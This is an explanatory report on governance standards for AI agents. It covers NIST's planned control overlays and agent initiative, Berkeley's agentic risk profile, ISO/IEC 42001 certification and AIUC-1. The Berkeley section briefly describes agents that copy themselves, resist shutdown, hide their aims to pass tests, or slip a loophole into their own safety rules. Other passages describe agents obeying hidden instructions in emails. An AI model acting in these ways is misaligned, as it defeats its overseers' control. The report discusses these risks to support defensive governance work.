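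The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It deals with securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Agents can be involved in all three, but the profile covers AI in general.

NIST also has a Risk Management Framework without "AI" in its name, a process for choosing and checking security controls on any information system. A supplier that advertises that it "follows the NIST framework" could therefore mean any of three documents.

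### How an overlay changes a control

A profile describes outcomes, while an overlay covers individual controls. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (optional additions to a control). Federal agencies must use it for their information systems, and many companies do so voluntarily. A companion document, SP 800-53B, groups the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, depending on how much damage a failure would do.

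An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system. Its writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* calls the result a "fully-specified" set of controls. Companies can ignore the AI overlays or, as NIST puts it, borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

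Least privilege, control AC-6 in the catalogue, shows how much work an agent overlay would involve. AC-6 limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access necessary for their assigned tasks. An invoice agent is such a process, so the catalogue already covers it. But it is hard to decide what access is necessary for an agent that chooses its own steps. NIST has not published its additions for agents, so the following only illustrates what they might be.

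**Selecting controls.** The January outline for the first overlay starts from the moderate baseline, which includes AC-6 and six of its ten enhancements. The baseline leaves out AC-6(8), which prevents specified software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. That enhancement would be a sensible addition to an agent overlay. If Priya may pay up to $5,000, an agent working for her should not be able to pay $20,000 just because it uses the finance department's account.

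An overlay can fill in values that a control leaves open. AC-6(7), for example, requires a regular review of privileges but lets each organisation decide how often. A yearly review may be enough for employees, whose jobs change slowly, but a developer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. An unnecessary tool would remain for six months on average under a yearly review, compared with about two weeks under a monthly one. An overlay for agents could require a monthly review and another whenever somebody changes the agent's tools, model or instructions.

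An overlay could modify the text of AC-6, which ties access to assigned tasks but doesn't require access to end with each task. For example, it could add that an agent's permission to pay an invoice expires when the agent has paid it.

**Supplementing with guidance.** An overlay would also have to explain what counts as one privilege. The guidance could recommend that companies define a payment privilege by supplier, amount and period, as with OAuth tokens. It would also have to address combinations of permissions that a company can justify individually, such as the lethal trifecta.

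For several agents working together, the overlay would also need a rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it holds for the task.

Under the catalogue text alone, a company might satisfy an auditor with a separate account for the agent and a record of its yearly review. The overlay's additions would let the auditor compare the agent's tools with its current tasks, or have the agent attempt a $6,000 payment to see whether it fails. But an overlay couldn't solve the problem Booth and colleagues raised about agents whose needs nobody can predict.

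The overlay also needs a clearer scope, because NIST has used more than one definition of an agent. Its single-agent use case describes systems that pursue "complex goals" with limited human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents, refers only to "a specified goal". A company could argue that a simple refunds agent has no complex goals and so falls outside the first definition, but it would find it much harder to exclude the agent from the second.

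### What NIST has published and what it has planned

The overlay project began on 14 August 2025, when NIST (2025) released a concept paper with five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it instead released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as those that screen credit applications.

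In the outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports. The first would explain the method, and the next three would cover predictive AI, generative AI and developers. The overlay for agents, IR 8605D, came last and combined the single-agent and multi-agent cases. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two reports by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June.

On 20 October, NIST's web page for the control overlays project still described all five use cases as "proposed". The only overlay text there was the January outline, so the first drafts were at least sixteen weeks late. If NIST published the first two drafts in January 2027 and one more each quarter, companies would get a draft of the agent overlay in October 2027, more than two years after the concept paper.

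NIST has made more progress with its list of attacks. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* had only a short section on agents. Hamin and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. NIST planned to draw on the 2025 edition for its agent overlay, so the new one could help with that work. It still deals with attacks, so it is unlikely to offer much on accidents.

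| Document | What it adapts or covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | AI in general | Final, January 2023 |
| Generative AI Profile | The AI framework, for generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | The Cybersecurity Framework, for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Predictive AI overlay (IR 8605A) | SP 800-53 | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
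| Adversarial Machine Learning (SP 2400-102) | Attacks, with a focus on agents | Draft, November 2026 |
| Agent overlay (IR 8605D) | SP 800-53 | Planned, last in its series |
| Critical infrastructure profile | The AI framework, for a group of industries | Concept note |

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's main programme for agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched on 17 February 2026. The programme has three pillars, listed in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Under the first, NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. The second supports open protocols for agents, and under it the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source projects and their security. The third is research into agents' identity and security.

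The pillars fit the division of labour described in earlier sections, in which companies and foundations write the specifications. NIST plans to inform that work rather than produce a rival to MCP or either ACS. This respects the companies' expertise but leaves them to decide which problems to standardize first.

Two requests for comment fed into the initiative. NIST (2026) took comments on the identity concept paper until 2 April, including suggestions for controls against prompt injection. CAISI published its request for information on agent security in January and closed it on 9 March. CAISI asked about threats to agents, ways to secure and test them, and ways to limit and monitor the environments where they work. The request was broader than NIST's attack taxonomy because it also treated harm without an attacker as a security risk, for example when an agent meets the letter of its goal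 in a way that nobody wanted.

CAISI planned listening sessions starting in April about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that one project covers healthcare, financial services and education. Stevie Bergman, head of applied systems at CAISI, said the centre could learn from pilots and evaluations in these industries and then publish papers and guidelines.

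The results so far are modest. As of early December, NIST's news list for the centre had ten items published since the launch. Three are evaluations of Chinese models. Others concern the statistics of evaluations, monitoring AI after release, and agreements with the government's purchasing agency and the nonprofit OpenMined. The October incident practices deal directly with agents, but the centre wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents and says only that they "may" apply to companies that deploy such agents.

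The centre also has many other tasks. Its NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists evaluating dangerous capabilities, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Voluntary standards and security guidelines together make up one item on the list.

### What the renaming changed

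Some of these projects are now hard to find because NIST renamed them after the "super intelligence" order of 29 September, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 20 October, NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems).

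The order didn't change what the documents cover, because it defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). It also doesn't require agencies to alter documents they have already issued, so the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its title. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a separate definition for legislation. If enacted, that definition could affect which systems future guidance covers.

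The new names mostly affect companies' searches and references. Someone who searches for "AI agent overlay" may miss a page about "SI agent systems". A contract that refers to COSAiS now uses the project's old name, and the project has yet to publish an agent overlay. The new edition of NIST AI 100-2 is numbered SP 2400-102, so a reader could mistake it for a new document.

### The "AI Agent Interoperability Profile"

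Blogs and AI-assisted research notes often repeat the claim that NIST will publish an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in late 2026. Meta Intelligence, for example, says that a first version will come out in the fourth quarter and that the initiative uses A2A and MCP as baselines for interoperability. If this were true, companies would have a reason to wait for the profile before deciding on protocols.

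No NIST page on the initiative supports the claim. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead but doesn't name a profile or a date. Neither the initiative's page nor the centre's news list mentions a profile. The overlay project includes planned documents for agents, but they concern security controls, not whether agents can work together.

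The blog also gets checkable details wrong. It describes the three pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, whereas NIST's are industry-led standards, community-led protocols and research. NIST's launch announcement and initiative page don't mention A2A or MCP. An official could have mentioned a profile at a meeting. More likely, somebody turned the vague promise of deliverables into a specific document and others repeated the claim, so companies shouldn't plan around the profile.

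### Berkeley's profile and other substitutes

The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the most detailed substitute for an official agent profile in February 2026. The 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues, builds on NIST's AI framework. PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, describes the profile's recommendations under each of the framework's four functions. The site often writes that the profile "mandates" or "requires" things, although Berkeley has no authority to impose requirements.

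Under **Govern**, the profile grades agents on a scale from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to roles. The profile also makes model developers responsible for building defences into planning and tool use, vendors for disclosing risks, and corporate buyers for writing safeguards into their contracts and finding out an agent's level of autonomy. Users are responsible for setting clear objectives and reviewing requests for approval.

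The scale is easy to apply, but it measures how much an agent does alone rather than how much harm it can do. An agent that sorts newsletters without supervision could be at L5, while one that prepares million-dollar transfers for a manager's approval would be lower. A company that relied only on the levels could oversee the newsletter agent more closely than the transfer agent. The profile partly corrects for this by recommending real-time failure detection, particularly for high-stakes actions that can't be undone.

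Under **Map**, the profile sorts risks into seven categories and covers much that the security lists omit. One category deals with errors that spread when agents reuse each other's false output. Loss of control includes agents that acquire resources, copy themselves or interfere with attempts to shut them down. The profile also considers agents that hide their aims to pass tests. In its example, a scheming agent helps draft its own safety rules and promotes one with a loophole it could use later.

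For **Measure**, the profile recommends testing agents together as well as separately, because an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm in a group. A company should compare a group of agents with single agents that each do part of the same task, and with people where possible, then repeat the tests with parts of the system broken or a deadline approaching. In security tests, assessors look first at fixed protections outside the model, then at how well the model resists hostile instructions. This order fits the evidence from runtime policy checks, where rules outside the model worked better than instructions in the prompt.

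**Manage** has three tiers of oversight. Software monitors routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most critical. The profile goes well beyond the general framework on shutdown. An agent that tries to access systems outside its authorised scope should trigger an automatic shutdown, with a manual one as a last resort. The company should make sure the agent can't bypass either shutdown, and should investigate the cause before restarting the agent. The shutdown can also be partial. Priya's company could take away the invoice agent's payment tool and let it keep reading invoices.

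Some recommendations conflict. Full logs help a company find out what went wrong, but the profile acknowledges that they can amount to continuous surveillance of the people who work with the agent. It therefore recommends recording only what is needed for safety, security and accountability, encrypting the logs, and limiting how long they are kept. The company still has to decide which records it will need for an investigation before it knows what it will be investigating.

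According to the profile, methods for measuring deception, long-term harm and the behaviour of groups of agents are underdeveloped, so a company that tests for deception, as the profile recommends, may still be unable to trust a good result. Managing agents' risks also takes more resources than managing the risks of other general-purpose AI, and competition may lead companies to spend too little on it. A bank could probably apply most of the profile's 67 pages, but a shop with one refunds agent would have to pick a few recommendations, and the autonomy levels alone are a poor basis for choosing them.

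The Cloud Security Alliance has also drafted an agent profile of the NIST framework. A company that already uses the alliance's MAESTRO method could feed the threats it finds into the Map function. Neither unofficial profile has NIST's approval, so a customer that requires "NIST guidance for agents" in a contract still has to name the document it means.

These profiles also don't replace an overlay. Berkeley's profile recommends least privilege for tool access, but two companies could follow that advice and set very different limits and review dates. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* comes closer to an overlay, because it recommends controls from SP 800-53 for AI systems and discusses the risk that remains after a company applies them. It also points out that most organisations get their models from others and have little or no means of determining the risks. However, *SAFE-AI* covers AI systems in general,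 so a company would still have to work out the additions for agents itself.

### Whether NIST is too slow

Gary Phipps is among those who criticise NIST for working too slowly, in an article reposted on longform.social. He is head of customer success at Helmet Security, a startup that sells security for agents and benefits when customers feel they can't wait for official guidance. But events support the criticism. In the fourteen months between the overlay concept paper and the October update of the project page, OWASP published its ten risks, A2A reached version 1.0, and two competing control specifications appeared. Attackers had also begun to target OpenClaw, an agent that didn't exist when the project started.

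NIST officials see the pace differently. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's international engagement on AI standards, said that in practice "everyone's still deploying predictive machine learning systems", and that standards writers have barely worked out how to evaluate those. This is a reasonable argument for starting with predictive AI, although "everyone" is an exaggeration. A bank that uses an agent for invoices probably also uses older models to assess credit, and a mistake in those models can affect every applicant.

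There is also a case for waiting until practice settles. Federal agencies already assess their systems against SP 800-53, so many organisations could adopt an overlay quickly, along with any mistakes in it. If NIST had written detailed rules for policy checks in late 2025, before either ACS existed, companies might have had to rebuild their checks a few months later or keep an outdated design to satisfy an auditor.

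The case for waiting is stronger for protocols than for controls. NIST can recommend that an agent's permissions expire with its task, or that a company review them when the agent gets a new tool, without choosing between the two specifications called ACS. It could publish these additions as a draft and revise them after comments, as it is doing with the attack taxonomy. The recent incident practices also show that it can issue short guidance on agents while the technology is still changing.

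The overlay's delay also does not look like a deliberate decision to wait. NIST set a date for its first draft, replaced it with a later one, and missed that too, even though the draft concerned predictive AI, which Dunietz described as still the most common technology in practice. NIST gives no reason on the project page.

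## ISO/IEC 42001 and what it certifies about agents

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard published in December 2023, whereas NIST doesn't certify companies that follow its AI framework. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the standard requires policies, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool".

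An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that somebody is responsible for an agent, has considered its risks and keeps records of its work, but not how often the agent does the wrong thing.

### How the standard works

The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company that has one of those certificates can reuse much of its management system, including its internal audits.

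The company first sets the scope of its management system, meaning the parts of the business and the AI systems it covers. It then does a risk assessment, which covers threats to its own objectives, such as losing money on false refund claims. It also does an impact assessment, which covers the consequences for other people, such as a customer whose honest claim the agent refuses. Reducing a risk to the company can make the consequences for other people worse. If a shop makes its agent stricter about doubtful claims, it loses less money but turns away more honest customers.

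Next, the company chooses its controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). They cover subjects such as data, suppliers, and the design and monitoring of AI systems. The company then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and gives reasons for including or leaving out each control in the annex. For example, a shop that buys access to a finished model might leave out some controls on training data. Annex A has no control specifically for prompt injection, tool permissions or delegation between agents, but a company can add its own.

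Before the outside audit, the company must audit itself, with no one checking their own work, and senior managers must review the results. The outside audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready, then interviews employees and samples records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, but for a minor failure it only needs a plan to correct it.

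A certificate usually lasts three years. The auditor returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a full audit to renew the certificate.

### A refunds agent goes through certification

Suppose the shop from earlier wants a certificate that covers its refunds agent, which can pay up to $200 without asking anyone.

| Part of the standard | What the shop does | What the auditor sees |
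|---|---|---|
| Clause 4: context | Includes the refunds agent in the scope | Scope statement; list of AI systems |
| Clause 5: leadership | Makes the head of customer service responsible for the agent | AI policy; interview with the head of customer service |
| Clause 6: planning | Assesses false claims, hidden instructions and wrongly refused refunds, and chooses controls | Both assessments; statement of applicability |
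| Clause 7: support | Trains the employees who approve large refunds | Training records |
| Clause 8: operation | Controls changes to the agent's model, tools and instructions | Change records; a sample of refund logs |
| Clause 9: evaluation | Tracks complaints and wrong refunds, and audits itself | Monthly figures; internal audit report; minutes of the managers' review |
| Clause 10: improvement | Investigates wrong refunds and corrects the causes | Incident reports; evidence of the corrections |

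Clause 6 lets the shop bring in the agent standards described earlier. The shop could add a control under which software outside the model blocks any refund to a different card. The auditor can then inspect the rule, find a blocked refund in the log and check who has permission to change the rule. If the shop also gives the agent its own identity, the auditor can separate the agent's refunds from those that employees made.

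An audit like this can find problems that a test of the agent alone would miss. The auditor might see from the log that somebody has changed the agent's instructions four times since the spring, although the shop has records of only two changes. Or the auditor might find that the employee who approves large refunds doesn't know which signs of fraud to look for.

The standard doesn't require the auditor to attack the agent, for example by sending it an email with hidden instructions, measuring how many false claims it pays or looking for a payment tool that bypasses the policy check. Annex A includes a control on testing AI systems, but the shop chooses the tests and the pass mark. If the shop has tested the agent against ten crude attacks, the auditor can confirm that it did so and recorded the results.

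A company doesn't need a score from a behavioural test such as Agent-SafetyBench to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to Koch and Wellbrock, the benchmark's developers put 16 agents through 2,000 test cases, and none had a safety score above 60%. Newer agents may do better.

Sampling also limits what the auditor can learn about the agent's decisions. At 500 refunds a day, the agent makes about 180,000 a year. If 1% of them are wrong and the auditor checks 30 at random, the sample has a 74% chance of containing no wrong refunds. Even if it contains one, the auditor may not recognise it, because a false claim like the one about the broken lamp leaves a normal log entry.

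The agent can also change between visits. If the shop changes the agent's model or instructions once a month, it will make 36 changes during a three-year certificate. The auditor makes two surveillance visits in that time, before the renewal audit, and otherwise relies on the shop's own process for approving changes.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a test that helps identify which requirements suit this kind of audit. They ask whether software can observe the relevant event, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether there is time to intervene, and whether someone could later tell from the records what happened. The $200 limit meets all four conditions, so the shop should enforce it while the agent works. A duty to treat customers fairly is too vague for a fixed rule and needs human judgement, and the shop chooses its model supplier before the agent does anything. ISO/IEC 42001 is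 well suited to both, because they depend on how people in the company make decisions. For the $200 limit, the auditor can check that the shop has a rule and keeps records, but a direct test of the software would give better evidence.

### How agents can fall outside the certificate

The company sets the scope of its certification and can keep it narrow. The shop could certify its management of the software that recommends products and leave out the refunds agent. It could still truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and most customers would not read the scope.

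Certificates vary widely in scope. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. DNV's *Almawave earns ISO/IEC 42001 certification* describes an Italian software company's certificate, which covers the development, production and delivery of a single AI platform. A narrow scope can be legitimate. A company may want to start with its most important product, and a customer who buys that product gets the relevant assurance.

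The certificate that EY (2026) published for its Italian advisory company is much broader. It lists ten activities, from designing AI systems to using, monitoring and improving them, in support of work such as managing clients' data. Including use matters for a company that deploys agents, because a scope limited to development could leave out agents that the company buys from others. The certificate also gives the date of the statement of applicability, 31 January 2026, so a client can ask for that version and check whether it includes any controls on what agents may do.

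Some certificates explicitly cover products that include agents. *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (Thailand Business News, 2026) is a company announcement about the management system for a range of agents used in customer loyalty schemes. *Sisense Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for the AI Management System* (WindPress) is a similar announcement from a maker of data analysis software with agent features.

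A supplier's certificate doesn't cover its customers. If a shop builds its refunds agent on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock. The shop still decides which tools the agent has, how much it may pay and who reviews its decisions, and no auditor has looked at those choices. Likewise, if a retailer buys loyalty agents from a certified supplier and lets them give away too many points, the supplier's certificate doesn't cover the retailer's decision.

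A company can also add agents after the audit. A marketing manager might connect a new agent to the customer database without telling whoever maintains the list of AI systems. The agent would be outside a scope limited to AI in customer service. If the scope covers all AI in the company, the agent is included, but the auditor can't examine an unlisted agent unless they find out about it some other way. A customer should therefore ask what the scope covers and which agents were on the company's list at the last audit.

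### Who checks the auditors

Certificates come from firms called certification bodies, and a national accreditation body can confirm that such a firm is competent and independent. Accreditation bodies include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. BSI (2026), a British certification body, announced in March that it was the first to hold accreditation from all three for ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate from an unaccredited body is much weaker evidence, because no outsider has checked the firm that issued it.

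The accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through an agreement under Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). Older certificates may refer instead to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ceased operations on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) that directs readers to Global ACI.

All certification bodies for management systems follow general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under these rules, a body can't advise a company on how to build its management system and then certify it, and someone outside the audit team must make the final certification decision. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the standard is meant to help these bodies show that they are competent, consistent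 and reliable. Accreditation bodies can use it as a criterion when they assess certification bodies.

AWS got its certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 set new requirements for auditors. AWS describes the certificate as accredited, so an accreditation body had already assessed the auditor under the general rules. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that certification became credible only in the second half of 2025, once the new requirements were in place. Expertise in AI still matters for auditing agents. An auditor who understands them will ask whether every payment tool sends its requests through the policy check, while one who has mainly audited factories may be satisfied with a written policy on responsible AI. ISO/IEC 42006 should make auditors more likely to ask about the payment tools, but it doesn't make the audit a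 test of the agent.

The number of accredited certification bodies is still growing. The German certification body DQS received its American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in February (DQS, 2026). In September, an Australian company became one of only four bodies accredited for the standard by the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

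### How many certificates there are and who holds them

ISO's annual survey is now a better source for the number of certified organisations than the unreliable websites that put it at about 100. The survey counts valid certificates from accredited certification bodies, and Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced in October that the latest edition includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. The figures are for 31 December 2025, two years after ISO published the standard.

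ISO/IEC 42001 must have only a small share of the more than 3.28 million certificates in the survey. ISO 9001 accounts for 1,611,729, ISO 14001 (environmental management) for 739,390 and ISO 45001 (health and safety at work) for 599,532. That leaves about 330,000, or a tenth of the total, for all other standards. Information security probably makes up a large part of this, since GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 a year earlier. ISO/IEC 42001 shares the rest with every remaining standard, most of them much older.

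Anyone who quotes the survey's figure for ISO/IEC 42001 should include its date, because several certification bodies were accredited after the count. Comparisons between years can also mislead. Kline reports in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that the total for ISO 9001 fell by 33.8% in the 2023 survey after China didn't report its numbers. A similar gap could distort the first few years of data on ISO/IEC 42001, when the totals are small.

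Even an exact count of certificates would not show how many agents they cover, because one certificate can cover a bank's 300 agents or a single product with no agents. Figures on AI use give some sense of how many companies might want a certificate. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, reports that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025.

The known holders fall into two broad groups. The first is companies that sell AI, including AWS, Almawave and Sisense. AI Governance Handbook also lists Anthropic, IBM (for its Granite models) and UiPath, which sells automation software. However, the handbook describes Anthropic's January 2025 certificate as the first, which can't be right because AWS had announced its own two months earlier. This error makes the handbook a less reliable source for the other names too.

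The second group uses AI in its own work. The handbook lists Changi Airport in Singapore, and IQ-EQ (2025), an international services group, announced its certificate in December 2025. IQ-EQ already had ISO certificates for information security and IT services, so it probably had less to build than a company without them. EY and KPMG Canada (2026) belong to both groups because they use AI and advise clients on governing it. Kareem Sadek, a partner at KPMG Canada, said that certification had given the firm experience it could share with clients who face the same questions.

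Corporate customers ask AI vendors for certificates, which gives vendors a reason to get certified and to announce it. A shop that runs one refunds agent has less to gain from announcing a certificate, so public announcements probably exaggerate vendors' share of certified companies. Still, there is no good evidence that many companies have certified the agents they deploy, as opposed to the products they sell.

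### Whether ISO is writing a standard for agents

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. The five ISO/IEC standards in Koch and Wellbrock's review cover AI management, risk, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems and the duties of governing bodies. Like the other official documents in the review, they leave out runtime checks, and they don't specify which records a company needs to reconstruct a disputed action. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 on tool permissions and delegation would save each company from inventing its own controls.

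It is unclear whether SC 42 has begun a document specifically about agents or, if so, what stage it has reached. A supplier who says one is coming should be able to name the project. ISO gives every project a stage number, from 10 for a new proposal to 60 for publication. For example, iTeh Standards lists ISO/IEC 42006 at stage 60.60, meaning it is published. ISO projects often take about three years, so even a proposal SC 42 accepted this month might not become a standard until late 2029. Companies that want certified controls on their agents before then will have to write the controls themselves or take them from another source.

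### Matching the standard with NIST's framework and the AI Act

Many companies have to deal with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act at the same time. If the legal, security and engineering departments each handle one of them, the company can end up with three lists of AI systems and three versions of the same risk assessment. Consultants sell crosswalks that match individual controls across the documents to reduce this duplication, but Dhiman argues that such matching can hide important differences.

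Dhiman, a technical programme manager in Virginia, compared the texts of the three documents, along with research and practitioners' guides, and matched their main concepts, such as roles, risks and types of evidence. He sorted the differences between the documents into five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they understand risk, their controls and the evidence they produce. The work they have in common falls into eight domains. The table shows four of these, with an invented example of a record from the refunds agent that could serve all three documents.

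| Domain | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Shared record for the refunds agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact | Article 9 | Map and Measure | Clause 6.1; impact assessment | Assessment of false claims and wrongly refused customers |
| Transparency and records | Articles 11–13 and 50 | "Accountable and transparent" characteristic | Documented information; statement of applicability | Log of refunds and the rules behind them |
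| Human oversight | Article 14 | Govern; guidance on people working with AI | Oversight controls in Annex A | Procedure for approving refunds over $200 |
| Suppliers | Supply-chain duties; rules for general-purpose AI | Guidance on third parties in the Generative AI Profile | Supplier controls in Annex A | Contract with the model's supplier |

The matches are plausible and could save a company a lot of duplicate work, but they don't mean that one document can replace another. The standard applies to an organisation, while the Act regulates particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. A company-wide policy requiring human review of important decisions could satisfy an ISO auditor, but a high-risk system under the Act also needs suitable oversight of its own. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the law. European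 harmonised standards, once the EU adopts them, would provide the missing legal link between following a standard and complying with the Act.

A system's risk rating can also differ between the documents. Under the Act, the rating depends largely on whether the system's intended purpose is on a list. Credit scoring is on the list, so a bank's scoring system is high-risk even if careful tests find few problems. The shop's refunds agent is probably not on it, yet an assessment under NIST's framework could find a serious risk of fraud. Dhiman recommends recording each result separately, which is sensible because an average would hide both the bank's legal duty and the shop's likely losses.

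Dhiman checked the scheme against known difficulties in combining the three documents and worked through two examples, one that helps radiologists prioritise scans and one that scores credit. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in a company over time, so the promised savings are unproven. He says he derived his eight domains independently and that they resemble those in an earlier paper on transport systems. Since he also cites that paper in support of his domains, the similarity is weak confirmation.

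Neither example is an agent, since both systems produce a score or ranking that somebody else acts on. This is the biggest gap for companies with agents. Dhiman concedes that the three documents only partly address agents, and the same is true of his domains. Priya's delegation to agent A, and agent A's to agent B, would involve at least oversight, security and suppliers. A company could fill in all three parts of the register without checking that each agent received less authority than whoever delegated to it.

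### What a process certificate proves

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can follow a good process and still have a badly behaved agent. The shop could assess its risks, train its employees, keep every record and still lose thousands of dollars a month to false claims. Its auditor could find nothing wrong, as long as the shop had noticed the losses and managers had decided to accept them. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. This is good evidence that Amazon maintained its management system, but very little evidence of what an agent built on Bedrock will do.

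A second version of the objection is that employees may write documents for the auditor that nobody uses afterwards. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who fails many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation helps prevent this, but the accreditation body sees only some of the audits.

Supporters reply that somebody has to be responsible for an agent before other checks can help. Suppose a security team finds that a company's refunds agent will send money to a new account if someone emails it an instruction to do so. If nobody owns the agent, the team's report may go unanswered while customer service and IT each assume the other will act. A certified company should have a named owner, a procedure for correcting the fault and an auditor who may ask about it the following year. A complete list of agents is just as basic, since a company can't test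 or switch off an agent it doesn't know about.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Sadek says that boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 directly addresses the lack of mature governance, without requiring a company to choose a particular protocol or policy engine.

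Evidence from older standards could help show how much a certificate achieves, but the existing evidence is limited. LineaEDP's *Certificazione accreditata*, from the Italian trade press, reports that companies with accredited information security certificates are more secure and less exposed to attacks than uncertified companies. Certification could be the cause, or the companies that seek it could already take security more seriously or be able to afford better staff. A more convincing study would follow similar companies over several years and compare their losses before and after some of them became certified.

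The history of ISO 9001 partly supports the sceptics. Kline raises concerns about the quality of certifications and cites an estimate of 26,833 ISO 9001 certificates in the United States, down from 45,000 in 2006. This 40% fall suggests that many American companies, or their customers, stopped finding the certificate worth its cost. However, factory closures and company mergers may explain some of the fall, and the number of certificates doesn't measure product quality.

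On balance, the supporters are right about responsibility, but the critics are right about behaviour. Trout and colleagues want more prescriptive standards for agents, like those Underwriters Laboratories wrote for electrical products, and accreditation for the auditors who would check them. Trout works for a company that develops insurance for agents, so he has a commercial interest in such standards, but the gap he describes is real. The issuers of newer certificates, such as AIUC-1 and STAR for AI, hope to fill part of it.

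Until a company has results from tests like these, its customers can still get more from its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by asking for the scope and the statement of applicability, then for the latest security test of the specific agent that will handle their money or data. If the management system is well run, the company should be able to easily find the test report and the name of the person who had to fix the problems it found.

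## Certificates and insurance made for agents

An auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001 without running test attacks on its agents. Two newer certificates deal with agents more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, tests individual agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for them. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI adds detailed security controls to audits that companies already undergo.

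AIUC-1 gives better evidence of how an agent behaves. However, AIUC has a conflict of interest, and its insurance business only partly offsets it.

### AIUC-1

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, who helped run the AI testing organisation METR.

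The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Agent Security Harness' *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification* lists some of them, such as limiting the data an agent collects (A003), keeping an audit log (E015) and having a third party test for harmful output (C010).

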